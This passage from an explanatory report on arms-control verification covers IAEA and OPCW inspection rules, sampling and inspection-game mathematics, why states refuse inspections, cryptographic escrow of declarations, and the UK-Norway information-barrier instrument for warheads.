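- its plans for the next ten years of nuclear development

These items help because a secret weapons programme needs equipment such as centrifuges as well as uranium. A factory that makes far more centrifuge rotor tubes than the declared enrichment plants need would raise questions. The IAEA can also ask an importing state to confirm what an exporter reported.

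The protocol does not let the IAEA check all this systematically, but gives inspectors "complementary access" under rules that depend on the place. They may selectively visit any spot on a declared nuclear site, or a declared uranium mine, to check for undeclared material and activities. If a research laboratory or centrifuge factory has no nuclear material, they may visit it only to resolve a question or inconsistency in the declaration.

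For the same reason, inspectors may also ask to visit any other location, including one the state never mentioned. They must start with environmental samples there, and may look around or use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the matter. If the state cannot let them in, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them at adjacent locations or in some other way. This right is much broader than routine access, but the inspectors first need some reason to pick the place.

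The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with its reasons. Inspectors already on a nuclear site for another inspection can ask to enter any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Before requesting access over an inconsistency, the IAEA must let the state explain it, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

A state can ask for managed access to prevent the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. It may, for example, cover a machine or keep inspectors out of part of a room. But the arrangements must not stop the IAEA from obtaining "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The text does not define "credible assurance", so inspectors and hosts have to decide case by case how much is enough.

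With the protocol, the IAEA can therefore assess completeness more widely, by looking for signs of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country, though it still cannot prove that none exist. When it has evaluated enough information and found no such signs, it draws what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Without a protocol, its conclusion covers only declared material. According to an EU statement to the Board, 75 states had the broader conclusion, and the IAEA was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force.

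The protocol binds only states that accept it. As of 30 June 2025, 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA, and 138 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive agreement without a protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. For these states, the IAEA has to rely on its older powers. States with nuclear weapons can choose which of the protocol's measures to accept.

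States with very little nuclear material can also sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the ordinary safeguards rules. The IAEA's Board decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness and revised it. The IAEA reported for 2024 that 15 states still used the original version, and it no longer draws safeguards conclusions about them.

### Chemical weapons and chemical plants

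The Chemical Weapons Convention has one set of rules for weapons and another for industry. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare whether it has chemical weapons and list their types, quantities and locations. It must also declare any plant that has made them since 1946. OPCW inspectors check the stockpile against the list, seal or monitor the stores, and watch the state destroy the weapons. The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in 2023, but undeclared weapons may remain. Syria, for example, declared 26 sites connected with its programme, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved.

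Industry is harder to monitor, since many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol can be turned into mustard gas, but it is also a solvent for inks and dyes. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with stricter rules for chemicals that have fewer peaceful uses.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A state may hold up to one tonne of these in total for research, medicine or protection, such as testing gas masks. Inspectors monitor the few facilities that make them. The table shows the rules for the rest of the industry.

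| | Schedule 2, e.g. thiodiglycol | Schedule 3, e.g. phosgene | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| State declares sites above | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year (30 for some types) |
| Sites open to routine inspection above | Ten times those amounts | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Notice before inspectors reach the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
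| Maximum length of inspection | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The last column matters because a plant that has never made a scheduled chemical may have the equipment to make one. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

### How the OPCW chooses a plant

Each Schedule 2 site open to inspection gets an initial visit. The OPCW then decides how often to return, up to twice a year, based on the risk it thinks the site poses.

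The OPCW uses a computer program to randomly choose which Schedule 3 sites to inspect. The program weights the selection to spread inspections fairly across the world and to take account of what the OPCW knows about each site. The selection of other chemical plants works similarly, but states can also propose factors to consider.

The convention caps the combined number of inspections a state receives each year at its Schedule 3 and other chemical sites. The cap is three plus 5 percent of the number of such sites it declares, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 200 sites would receive at most 3 + 10 = 13 inspections. For a state with 1,000 sites, the formula gives 53, so the limit of 20 applies. At that rate, each site would be inspected once every 50 years on average. A company hiding a violation might accept that risk, although it could not know when inspectors would come.

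During the visit, inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of undeclared scheduled chemicals, especially those in Schedule 1. They concentrate on the declared plant. If they need to see other parts of a Schedule 3 site to clear up an ambiguity, they must agree with the host on how much access they will have.

A facility agreement between the state and the OPCW can settle many of these details in advance for a particular site. Schedule 1 facilities need one, and so do Schedule 2 sites unless both sides agree to do without. The agreement can specify where inspectors may go, where they may take samples, what equipment they may use and which safety rules they must follow. Under the OPCW's model agreement for Schedule 1 facilities, a disputed change to these arrangements can apply provisionally, and if the two sides still disagree when the inspection ends, the inspectors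 can record the issue in their preliminary findings.

### An instrument that withholds most of what it measures

To check for banned chemicals, inspectors may ask for a sample from a tank, pipe or waste drum. Plant staff normally take it while the inspectors watch, and the host may keep part of it. The inspectors analyse it on site if possible.

The usual instrument is a gas chromatograph connected to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the mixture through a long, thin column, and different chemicals come out at different times. The mass spectrometer then breaks each chemical into charged fragments and records how heavy they are and how many there are of each. The resulting pattern, called a mass spectrum, helps identify the chemical.

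A full printout would show inspectors far more than they need, and could reveal a company's solvents, by-products and intermediate chemicals. A competitor might work out from these how the company makes a product. The OPCW's instruments can therefore run in a restricted mode, in which software compares the spectra with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and displays only the matches.

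Suppose a sample contains 40 chemicals, one of which forms when sarin breaks down. In restricted mode, the instrument would show the inspector only that one. If the sample contained only the company's own ingredients, the instrument would report no match. The instrument therefore acts as an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed answer.

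Since the inspector cannot examine the raw data, the software has to do analysis that a chemist would normally do. Two chemicals may leave the column at almost the same moment, which mixes their fragments together. To separate them, AMDIS, a program that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed with Defense Department funding, looks for fragments whose signals rise and fall together. It treats each such group as one chemical, reconstructs that chemical's spectrum and scores it against the library. The time at which the chemical left the column provides a second check.

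The restriction is acceptable because inspectors only need to know whether scheduled chemicals are present, and the names of the solvents usually do not help. But the instrument can recognise only chemicals in its library. Some schedule entries cover large families of related chemicals, including many that nobody has made, so a chemical can be banned without having a reference spectrum.

A chemical can also be missing from the schedules. Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in Britain in 2018, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The convention's parties did not add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until 2019. Using any toxic chemical as a weapon was already illegal, but an instrument that reported only scheduled chemicals would not have reported the Novichok agent.

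Both sides also have to trust the software. The host needs to know that the instrument does not secretly store the full data, and the inspectors need to know that nobody has removed an entry from the library. If the result is unclear, the host can agree to show more of the data. If the host does not agree, the inspectors may send samples to outside laboratories, where the host has less control over what people learn from them.

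### Challenge inspections

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members, or 31, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The Council can stop it only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the country that requested the inspection nor the country to be inspected may take part in the decision.

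The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. The accuser draws a boundary around the area it wants inspected, and the host may propose another that encloses the whole original area. If there is no agreement within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site, the host's boundary applies. This can keep inspectors further away at first, but the host must let them into the area originally requested within 108 hours of their landing. They then have up to 84 hours to inspect it.

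Four and a half days is long enough to hide a lot of evidence. The inspectors can watch the exits and search departing vehicles other than private cars, so removing anything large is risky. Chemical traces may also survive a hurried cleaning. But documents are easy to destroy, and a small laboratory might be dismantled in time.

The host and the inspectors negotiate managed access inside the boundary. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it denies them access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the place is unrelated to the suspected violation.

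The CFE Treaty let a host refuse a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to let inspectors in but allows it to limit what they see. This lets an honest state protect an unrelated military secret without looking guilty, while denying a cheater the option of turning the team away.

Even so, no party had used this right by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect. A request is a public accusation, and if inspectors arrive too late or the accuser has picked the wrong building, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence. The accuser may also have to reveal how it obtained its information, and the Council can make it pay for an inspection it judges abusive. Governments have preferred other routes. In a November 2026 statement from the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the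 battlefield in Ukraine and said the OPCW should next identify those responsible.

### Who sets the scope, and what follows a refusal

| | Who sets the scope | Who can widen it | If the state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA comprehensive agreement | IAEA and state, by agreeing on strategic points | IAEA with the state's consent, or the Board in urgent cases | Board can report the matter to the UN |
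| Additional Protocol | State declares sites and activities | IAEA can name other places, with reasons | State must offer other means for some places; Board can act |
| Chemical convention, routine | Schedules, thresholds and facility agreements | Inspectors, within limits agreed with the host | Executive Council takes up the case |
| Chemical convention, challenge | Accusing state names the place | No further site without a new request | Council and full conference can respond, and refer grave cases to the UN |

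IAEA special inspections and OPCW challenge inspections differ most in what happens when there is no agreement. An IAEA special inspection needs the state's consent or the Board's intervention, while an OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it. On paper, this gives OPCW inspectors the stronger right to reach an undeclared site. In practice, the IAEA has one important advantage, because its own staff can propose a visit when they notice an inconsistency. OPCW inspectors who suspect an undeclared site have to wait for a government to make the accusation.

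Both systems can also update their technical lists without renegotiating the whole treaty. The IAEA's Board can amend the protocol's lists of equipment and activities on the advice of experts, and the change takes effect four months later. The chemical convention has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules, which was used to add Novichok agents. The Executive Council also approves new entries in the OPCW's analytical database. Neither system allows an inspector to add a new item to the lists during a visit.

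The IAEA's rules on refusal are unusually favourable to the inspectors. Under the template for comprehensive agreements, the Board can act if the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has diverted no nuclear material, even without finding that diversion occurred. A state that keeps inspectors out therefore gives the Board grounds to act against it, even if it has diverted nothing. In January 2026, the IAEA told Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material (IAEA, 2026).

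The IAEA's Board must give the state a chance to reassure it, and can then report the case to the UN Security Council. The OPCW can suspend a state's rights under the convention and also take serious cases to the UN. Neither organisation can force its way into a building. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

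## Theory: how much checking a declaration needs

New START allowed 18 inspections a year, but the treaty does not explain why 18 should be enough. Statisticians can calculate what a given number of checks would catch. Game theorists have studied how a cheater would respond to the checks, and political scientists have studied why states so often refuse them.

### Sampling a list

Suppose a state declares 200 containers of plutonium, but ten are empty. Inspectors need to find only one empty container to disprove the declaration, so they can open a random sample and accept a small risk of missing all ten.

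Call the number of declared items *N*, the number of false ones *d* and the sample size *n*. Each false item has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them stay out is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If inspectors will accept a chance *b* of missing them all, they need a sample of about

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

With ten empty containers and an accepted risk of 10 percent, *b*^(1/*d*) is 0.1^(1/10), or 0.794. The formula gives 200 × 0.206 = 41.1, so inspectors need about 42 checks. If only one container is empty, they need 200 × 0.9 = 180 checks, because they have to open 90 percent of the containers to have a 90 percent chance of opening a particular one.

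The length of the list matters much less than the number of false entries. If 5 percent of the entries are false, as in the example with ten empty containers, lists of 2,000 and 20,000 entries both need 46 checks.

Inspectors do not know *d*, so they have to decide how small a violation they want to catch. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, its estimate of the material needed for one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, describe the agency's measure as the probability of finding at least one defective item when enough are defective to yield a significant quantity. If each container holds 0.8 kg of plutonium, a thief has to empty ten, and checking 42 containers is enough. If each holds 8 kg, the thief needs only one, and inspectors have to check 180.

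The formula is a good approximation here, since an exact calculation for the ten empty containers gives 41. A bigger problem is that it treats all the containers as equally heavy. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, warned that weights generally differ to some extent, and a sensible thief would empty the heaviest containers first. Suppose inspectors think each container holds 2 kg, so they plan for four empty ones and open 88. If two containers actually hold 4 kg each, the thief needs to empty only those two, and the chance of catching the theft drops from 90 to 69 percent. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* studies this case with randomly varying weights and an operator who empties as few items as possible.

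The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a false item when they check it. They would notice an empty container, but a thief could instead take 40 g from each of the 200 containers, which also adds up to 8 kg. Every container would then be false, so three checks would be plenty according to the formula, but inspectors with a crude instrument might not notice 40 g missing from 800 g. The IAEA's statistical manual therefore calculates sample sizes separately for pass-or-fail checks and for accurate measurements. Inspectors can check many items crudely to find large amounts missing from a few, and measure a few items precisely to find small amounts missing from many.

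The same arithmetic works for site visits. Suppose a state declares 35 sites, two of them falsely, and inspectors visit ten at random. The chance that they miss both false sites is (25/35) × (24/34), or 50 percent. If both declarations stay false for three years and inspectors choose ten of the 35 sites at random each year, the chance that they miss both every year falls to 13 percent.

That is optimistic, because inspectors may visit a falsely declared site and not notice the problem. A New START team counted the warheads on only one missile per visit. If inspectors at a falsely declared site notice the problem half the time, ten visits have only a 27 percent chance of exposing a false declaration.

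Inspectors sample only from the 200 declared containers, so even checking all 200 would not reveal items left off the list, such as the missiles in the undeclared warehouse described earlier.

### Measuring what cannot be counted

Much of the material in a nuclear plant is powder or liquid, so inspectors have to rely on the material balances described earlier. This is harder at larger plants because measurement errors grow with the size of the plant, while the amount of material needed for a bomb stays the same.

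Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure its annual balance to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The plant could easily show a gap of 80 kg when no plutonium was missing, and it might show no gap even if it had lost enough for ten bombs.

Suppose the 80 kg is a standard error, the typical size of a random error. If inspectors want at most a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest plant, they can raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds about 132 kg. If somebody steals 8 kg, the chance of an alarm is 6 percent, compared with 5 percent if nobody steals anything. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs, before the chance of an alarm reached 95 percent.

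Measuring more often helps a bit. A monthly balance would cover 667 kg with an error of about 7 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out better. But the thief can take 0.7 kg a month instead. And if inspectors run 12 tests a year, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they will accuse an honest plant in almost half of all years. The cause of the errors also matters, because random errors partly cancel over a year, but a scale that always reads 1 percent high produces the same error every month.

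The analysis so far has assumed that the operator's figures are honest. An operator who has stolen plutonium could record false weights to make the books balance, so inspectors remeasure some of the items. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016) explains that the agency combines the operator's figure for missing material with paired measurements, usually one by the operator and one by an inspector. False weights show up as differences between the two measurements in a pair. Because an operator could leave part of a loss in the missing-material figure and cover the rest with false weights, the IAEA's manual includes a test that combines that figure with the paired differences.

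These tests work only if inspectors know how large the measurement errors normally are and if nothing leaves the area unmeasured. At a large plant, inspectors also need seals and cameras, because the material balance alone could not reveal the theft of enough material for one bomb.

### Inspection as a game

The sampling formula assumes that the false items stay in place. But a cheater who can see when inspectors come would rather act when they are away. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the mathematics of this problem, which researchers began studying for arms control in the 1960s. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was one of the first to work on it. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), he asked how an inspector should use a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or series of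 events.

The smallest interesting case has two months and one inspection. The cheater wants to commit one violation, and gains 1 if it goes undetected or loses 1 if caught. If the inspector always comes in the same month, the cheater can commit the violation in the other, so the inspector has to choose the month at random.

The inspector should come in the first month only one time in three. Using the inspection then lets the cheater act safely in the second month, whereas saving it makes a second-month inspection certain and deters the cheater. At these odds, cheating immediately gives the cheater 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting also gives 1/3, because one time in three the inspection has already happened. At fifty-fifty, waiting would give the cheater 1/2.

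von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends Dresher's game to repeated violations and to different rewards and penalties. For one planned violation, 12 months and three inspections, the formula for the cheater's average gain reduces to

165 / (*f*³ + 12*f*² + 66*f* + 220)

Here *f* is the penalty for being caught, as a multiple of the prize for an undetected violation. With the same three inspections, cheating can be attractive or almost worthless, depending on the penalty. The cheater expects to gain 0.75 of the prize if being caught only means losing the prize, 0.55 if the penalty equals the prize, and 0.05 if the penalty is ten times the prize.

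Real penalties may be closer to the bottom of this range. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, adding inspections would deter cheating less than it does in models that assume large penalties.

Another advantage of random timing in von Stengel's game is that the inspector does not need to know how many violations the cheater plans or has already got away with. The inspector's best odds of inspecting in a given month depend only on how many months and inspections are left.

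An inspector also benefits from announcing the odds of an inspection, but not the dates. Building on Maschler's 1966 work, von Stengel considers a game in which a detected violation hurts both sides and the inspector can commit to a random schedule in advance. A would-be cheater then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. After the last one, nothing deters cheating until the period ends, so an inspector with a yearly quota has good reason not to use up all its visits early in the year.

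The model assumes that an inspection always catches a violation committed that month, never raises a false alarm, and ends the game if it finds a violation. This suits violations that inspectors must catch as they happen, such as theft or a secret test. It suits an undeclared missile less well, because the missile is still there to be found the next month.

An agency that inspects several countries also has to decide how to divide its effort among them. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses this choice for two countries when inspections can miss violations. If each extra unit of effort improves detection by more than the one before, the agency should pick one country at random and concentrate on it. If each extra unit adds less, the agency should spread its effort over both. The first case might apply to large plants, where a few scattered hours of inspection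 might achieve nothing, and the second to small warehouses, where the first look inside might reveal most of what inspectors need to know.

### Why states refuse inspections

All these calculations assume that the host lets inspectors in. Hosts often refuse, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such refusals are the main reason there are so few agreements. Access that would reassure one state may also expose the other's weaknesses.

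In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. A deal saves both from an arms race or a war. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the arming state will keep the deal if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs *k* and has a chance *λ* of succeeding in each period, and success is worth *G*. The left side is what cheating puts at risk. *S* is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. The cheater loses it if the effort succeeds, since new weapons soon become obvious, or if the effort fails but monitoring detects it, which happens with probability *τ*.

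Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. The temptation is then 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5, and monitoring has to detect a failed effort at least 44 percent of the time. If the value of success, *G*, were 80, the required detection rate would rise to 67 percent, so imperfect monitoring is enough in both cases.

If monitoring only revealed cheating, the two states could always find enough of it to support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But monitoring may also help the monitoring state win a war. Beyond some level of access, that state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. A deal therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but no more than the inspected state can safely allow. If deterring cheating takes more access than that, no deal can work.

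What inspectors would see while checking compliance depends on the activity they are checking. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch fissile material production without going to many military sites. Turning the material into bombs takes less space and could happen at any of many bases, so a ban on it would need much more intrusive inspections.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods of arms competition. The most dramatic is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The Iraqi government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which the US government took as evidence of hidden weapons. Almost all the obstruction was at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. The United States was supporting coup attempts, and the CIA had penetrated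 earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection unnecessary because it would soon hear of any new one. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspection partly because it would have revealed how low British stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise of protection if it found out.

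In the INF negotiations of the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit secret American plants. After 1985 the negotiators settled for narrower access, including use of the factory-gate equipment described earlier. Inspectors could miss some violations under this arrangement, but both governments thought they could accept it.

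The documents are strong evidence that officials worried about exposure, but it is harder to show that these worries decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on what officials said during the negotiations to judge how severe the trade-off was, and then use that judgment to explain why the same negotiations succeeded or failed. A government that dislikes a deal for other reasons has a strong incentive to complain about spies. The three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

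The model also assumes that both governments would gain from a deal and can calculate its value. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects that rivals must first be open to an agreement, which does not seem to be the case today. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. According to the New Books Network, it argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

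### Technologies that are hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. They rate 24 military technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more inspectors will learn about other things. There are 29 cases because some technologies changed over time and are counted more than once.

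| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, e.g. long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, e.g. warships and tanks. States use their own intelligence or tightly limited inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, e.g. nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements possible with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | 5 cases, e.g. cyber weapons and recent drones. Almost no agreements |

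Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fell into it after 1970, and three rounds of talks on limiting them failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might reveal too much.

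The explanation for the missile agreements is less settled. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but limits succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe instead credit the Soviet Union's move of its missiles into silos. This made them easier to tell apart from space rockets, which still used large open launch sites. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence report that describes these physical differences. Both changes happened in the same few years, so comparing these two negotiations cannot separate their effects.

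The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and possessing biological weapons but has no system to verify compliance. Declared inventories are of little use here because germs multiply. Harris (2019), in *Dual Use Threats*, notes that a small seed stock can later produce a large amount of an agent, so monitoring the quantity in storage does not work well. OTA, the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, warned that a state could make a militarily significant quantity within days, using equipment much like that of a vaccine plant. The sampling formula is therefore little help, since inspectors could check every declared vial and still not know how much existed a few days later.

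The convention's negotiators deliberately left out verification because it would have required inspections that the Soviet Union considered unacceptable. The Soviet Union then violated the convention on a large scale, and other countries struggled to detect the violations. A later attempt to add a verification protocol also failed, partly because drug and biotechnology companies feared for their trade secrets.

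Vaynman and Volpe themselves count the convention as only moderate support for their theory, which would have predicted no treaty at all. They suggest that Washington signed because it saw little military value in germ weapons and assumed that Moscow would have little reason to cheat. There is a further problem. They give chemical and biological technology the same ratings, with few military uses and many civilian ones, yet place them in different parts of the table. Their explanation is that the chemical industry was already heavily regulated and had fewer secrets left to lose. This is plausible, but it comes from looking at the two industries in detail, and the ratings alone would not have predicted which of them would accept inspectors. (They also expect AI to fall into the dead zone, although their 24 cases exclude components such as semiconductors.)

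### Committing to a list without showing it

North Korea might refuse to list its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, because the United States would have a list of targets if the talks collapsed. But if North Korea waited, it could adjust the list to match what the Americans seemed to know. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten propose that the state commit to its whole list at the start and reveal the entries one at a time.

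The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of digits. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string or find a second text that gives the same string. If a state publishes the hash of its declaration, it cannot change the declaration later without being caught. The state should include a long random number in the text, because otherwise an opponent could guess "ten missiles at Base 4", calculate the hash and see whether it matched.

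If the state hashed the whole list in one step, it would have to reveal everything at once. Philippe and colleagues therefore divide North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points, each representing an area roughly a mile on a side. For every point, the state writes down what is there, or that nothing is, and hashes the entry. It then hashes the results in pairs, hashes those in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which is the only one it publishes.

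To reveal one entry, the state hands over its text and the 18 or so other hashes needed to repeat the calculation from that entry to the top. If the result matches the published hash, the entry was in the original declaration. The other side learns nothing about any other entry. An entry can also have layers, so that the state first reveals only that a site exists and gives the number of warheads later, before an inspection.

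This also helps with undeclared sites, as long as somebody suspects the right place. Suppose American satellites spot something suspicious. Washington gives the coordinates, and North Korea has to open the entry for that location. If the entry lists a site, inspectors can visit later to check the details. If it lists nothing, North Korea has to accept a special inspection to prove that nothing is there. Since North Korea cannot know which locations the Americans will ask about, it has a reason to make the list complete from the beginning.

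The cryptography guarantees only that the declaration has not changed. The declaration may still be false, so inspectors have to check it on site. The items also have to stay where they were on the day of the commitment, so Philippe and colleagues combine the scheme with a freeze on movement between sites. If someone finds a weakness in the hash function, old secrets could leak or a state could swap in a false entry. Using several hash functions together reduces the risk of a swap.

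North Korea probably has 100 to 200 relevant sites, so a randomly chosen grid point would nearly always be empty. To sample sites at random, inspectors would have to draw from a numbered list that the state had also committed to. North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself and start with sites that everyone already knows about. Inspectors would learn much less that way.

A government could use the idea even without a treaty partner. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a state that promises to keep some of its missile silos empty and makes an encrypted declaration. A public random number generator then picks silos for the state to open, and anyone with satellite images can check them.

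Commitments ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off by postponing exposure until the two sides have had time to build some trust. The trade-off remains because every site that inspectors check must still be revealed.

### Who decides how much is enough

Two inputs to the sampling formula are matters of judgment and can't be calculated: the smallest violation worth catching, *d*, and the acceptable risk of missing it, *b*. For the 200 containers, a government worried about ten false entries would need 42 checks, while one worried about a single false entry would need 180.

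The IAEA faced this choice after its members agreed that safeguards should detect the diversion of "significant quantities" in a timely way. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agreement did not define the key terms. An advisory group of technical experts worked on them for several years and concluded that numbers were needed for the significant quantity, the time allowed for detection, the risk of detection a cheater should face, and the chance of a false alarm.

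Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) argues that experts cannot settle how much verification is adequate, because people's answers depend on how they see the other side and on whether they want an agreement at all. An opponent of a treaty can always find a smaller violation that inspectors might miss. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is so troublesome only because of the security trade-off. If intrusive inspections were safe for the host, governments could accept enough of them to satisfy their hawks. But some hawks would presumably oppose the treaty anyway.

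The 1963 test ban treaty, for example, did not cover underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. By then the Soviet Union was offering three and the United States was asking for seven. Inspectors would have investigated underground tremors that might have been either earthquakes or secret tests.

Suppose there were 100 such tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would catch it 3 percent of the time and seven would catch it 7 percent of the time. If five were tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 14 percent with three inspections and 31 percent with seven. In practice, inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors and done better, but nobody could say how much better without knowing how good the seismographs and the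 spies were.

So neither side could justify its number with the sampling mathematics. Three inspections might have been enough for someone who thought Moscow would not risk getting caught even once, while seven would have been far too few for someone who expected a single well-hidden test and thought it would matter.

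## Field trials: making an inspection result believable to a rival

Inspectors can see the missiles they count, but if a treaty limited warheads themselves, they would often see only a sealed container that the host said held a warhead. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, so inspectors could check the claim with a radiation detector from a few metres away. But a detailed gamma-ray reading would also show the exact mix of isotopes, and it could reveal how the weapon is built, because the materials around the plutonium distort the rays.

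Each side therefore has reason to distrust an instrument supplied by the other. The host fears that the inspectors' instrument will secretly store the full reading, and the inspectors fear that the host's will identify a container of scrap as a warhead. Specialists use "certification" for the host's checks on the equipment and "authentication" for the inspectors' checks. According to Mayhew and colleagues, decades of research have produced fairly mature systems for identifying warheads without revealing their secrets, but no treaty has used one yet.

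### Building an instrument that both sides can accept

The usual answer to the host's fear is an information barrier. The OPCW's chemical analysers have a mild version, which shows inspectors only the relevant chemicals. In 2007, Britain and Norway began building one that withholds far more. As Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe it, a detector records the energies of the gamma rays from a sealed container, and an electronic unit compares them with those expected from the declared material. The unit shows a green light if the material is there and a red light if it is absent or there is too little of it, then deletes all the recorded data.

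The two sides have to agree beforehand on what triggers a green light. They can test for attributes, such as the presence of plutonium or the ratio of its isotopes. With a narrow accepted range, a green light reveals almost as much as the reading itself, while a wide range lets a cheater more easily pass off other radioactive material as a warhead. Or they can compare each item with a template, a stored measurement of one warhead, and report only whether the two match. Every later result then depends on that first warhead being real, so inspectors might pick it at random from the declared stockpile.

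The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on attributes in their Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, which aimed to put surplus weapons material under IAEA inspection. Mayhew and colleagues report that the three parties developed a system with information barriers, but only for plutonium. Political support ran out before they had settled how to authenticate the equipment.

Authentication is hard because inspectors see only a coloured light, and a box that always shows green looks the same from the outside as one that works.

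Joint design helps because neither side can explain away an extra component when both have the circuit diagrams and the software. The British and Norwegian engineers used standard commercial parts. They also wrote the software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in assembly code, which is closer to the machine's own instructions. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), they wanted to find out which version was easier to authenticate.

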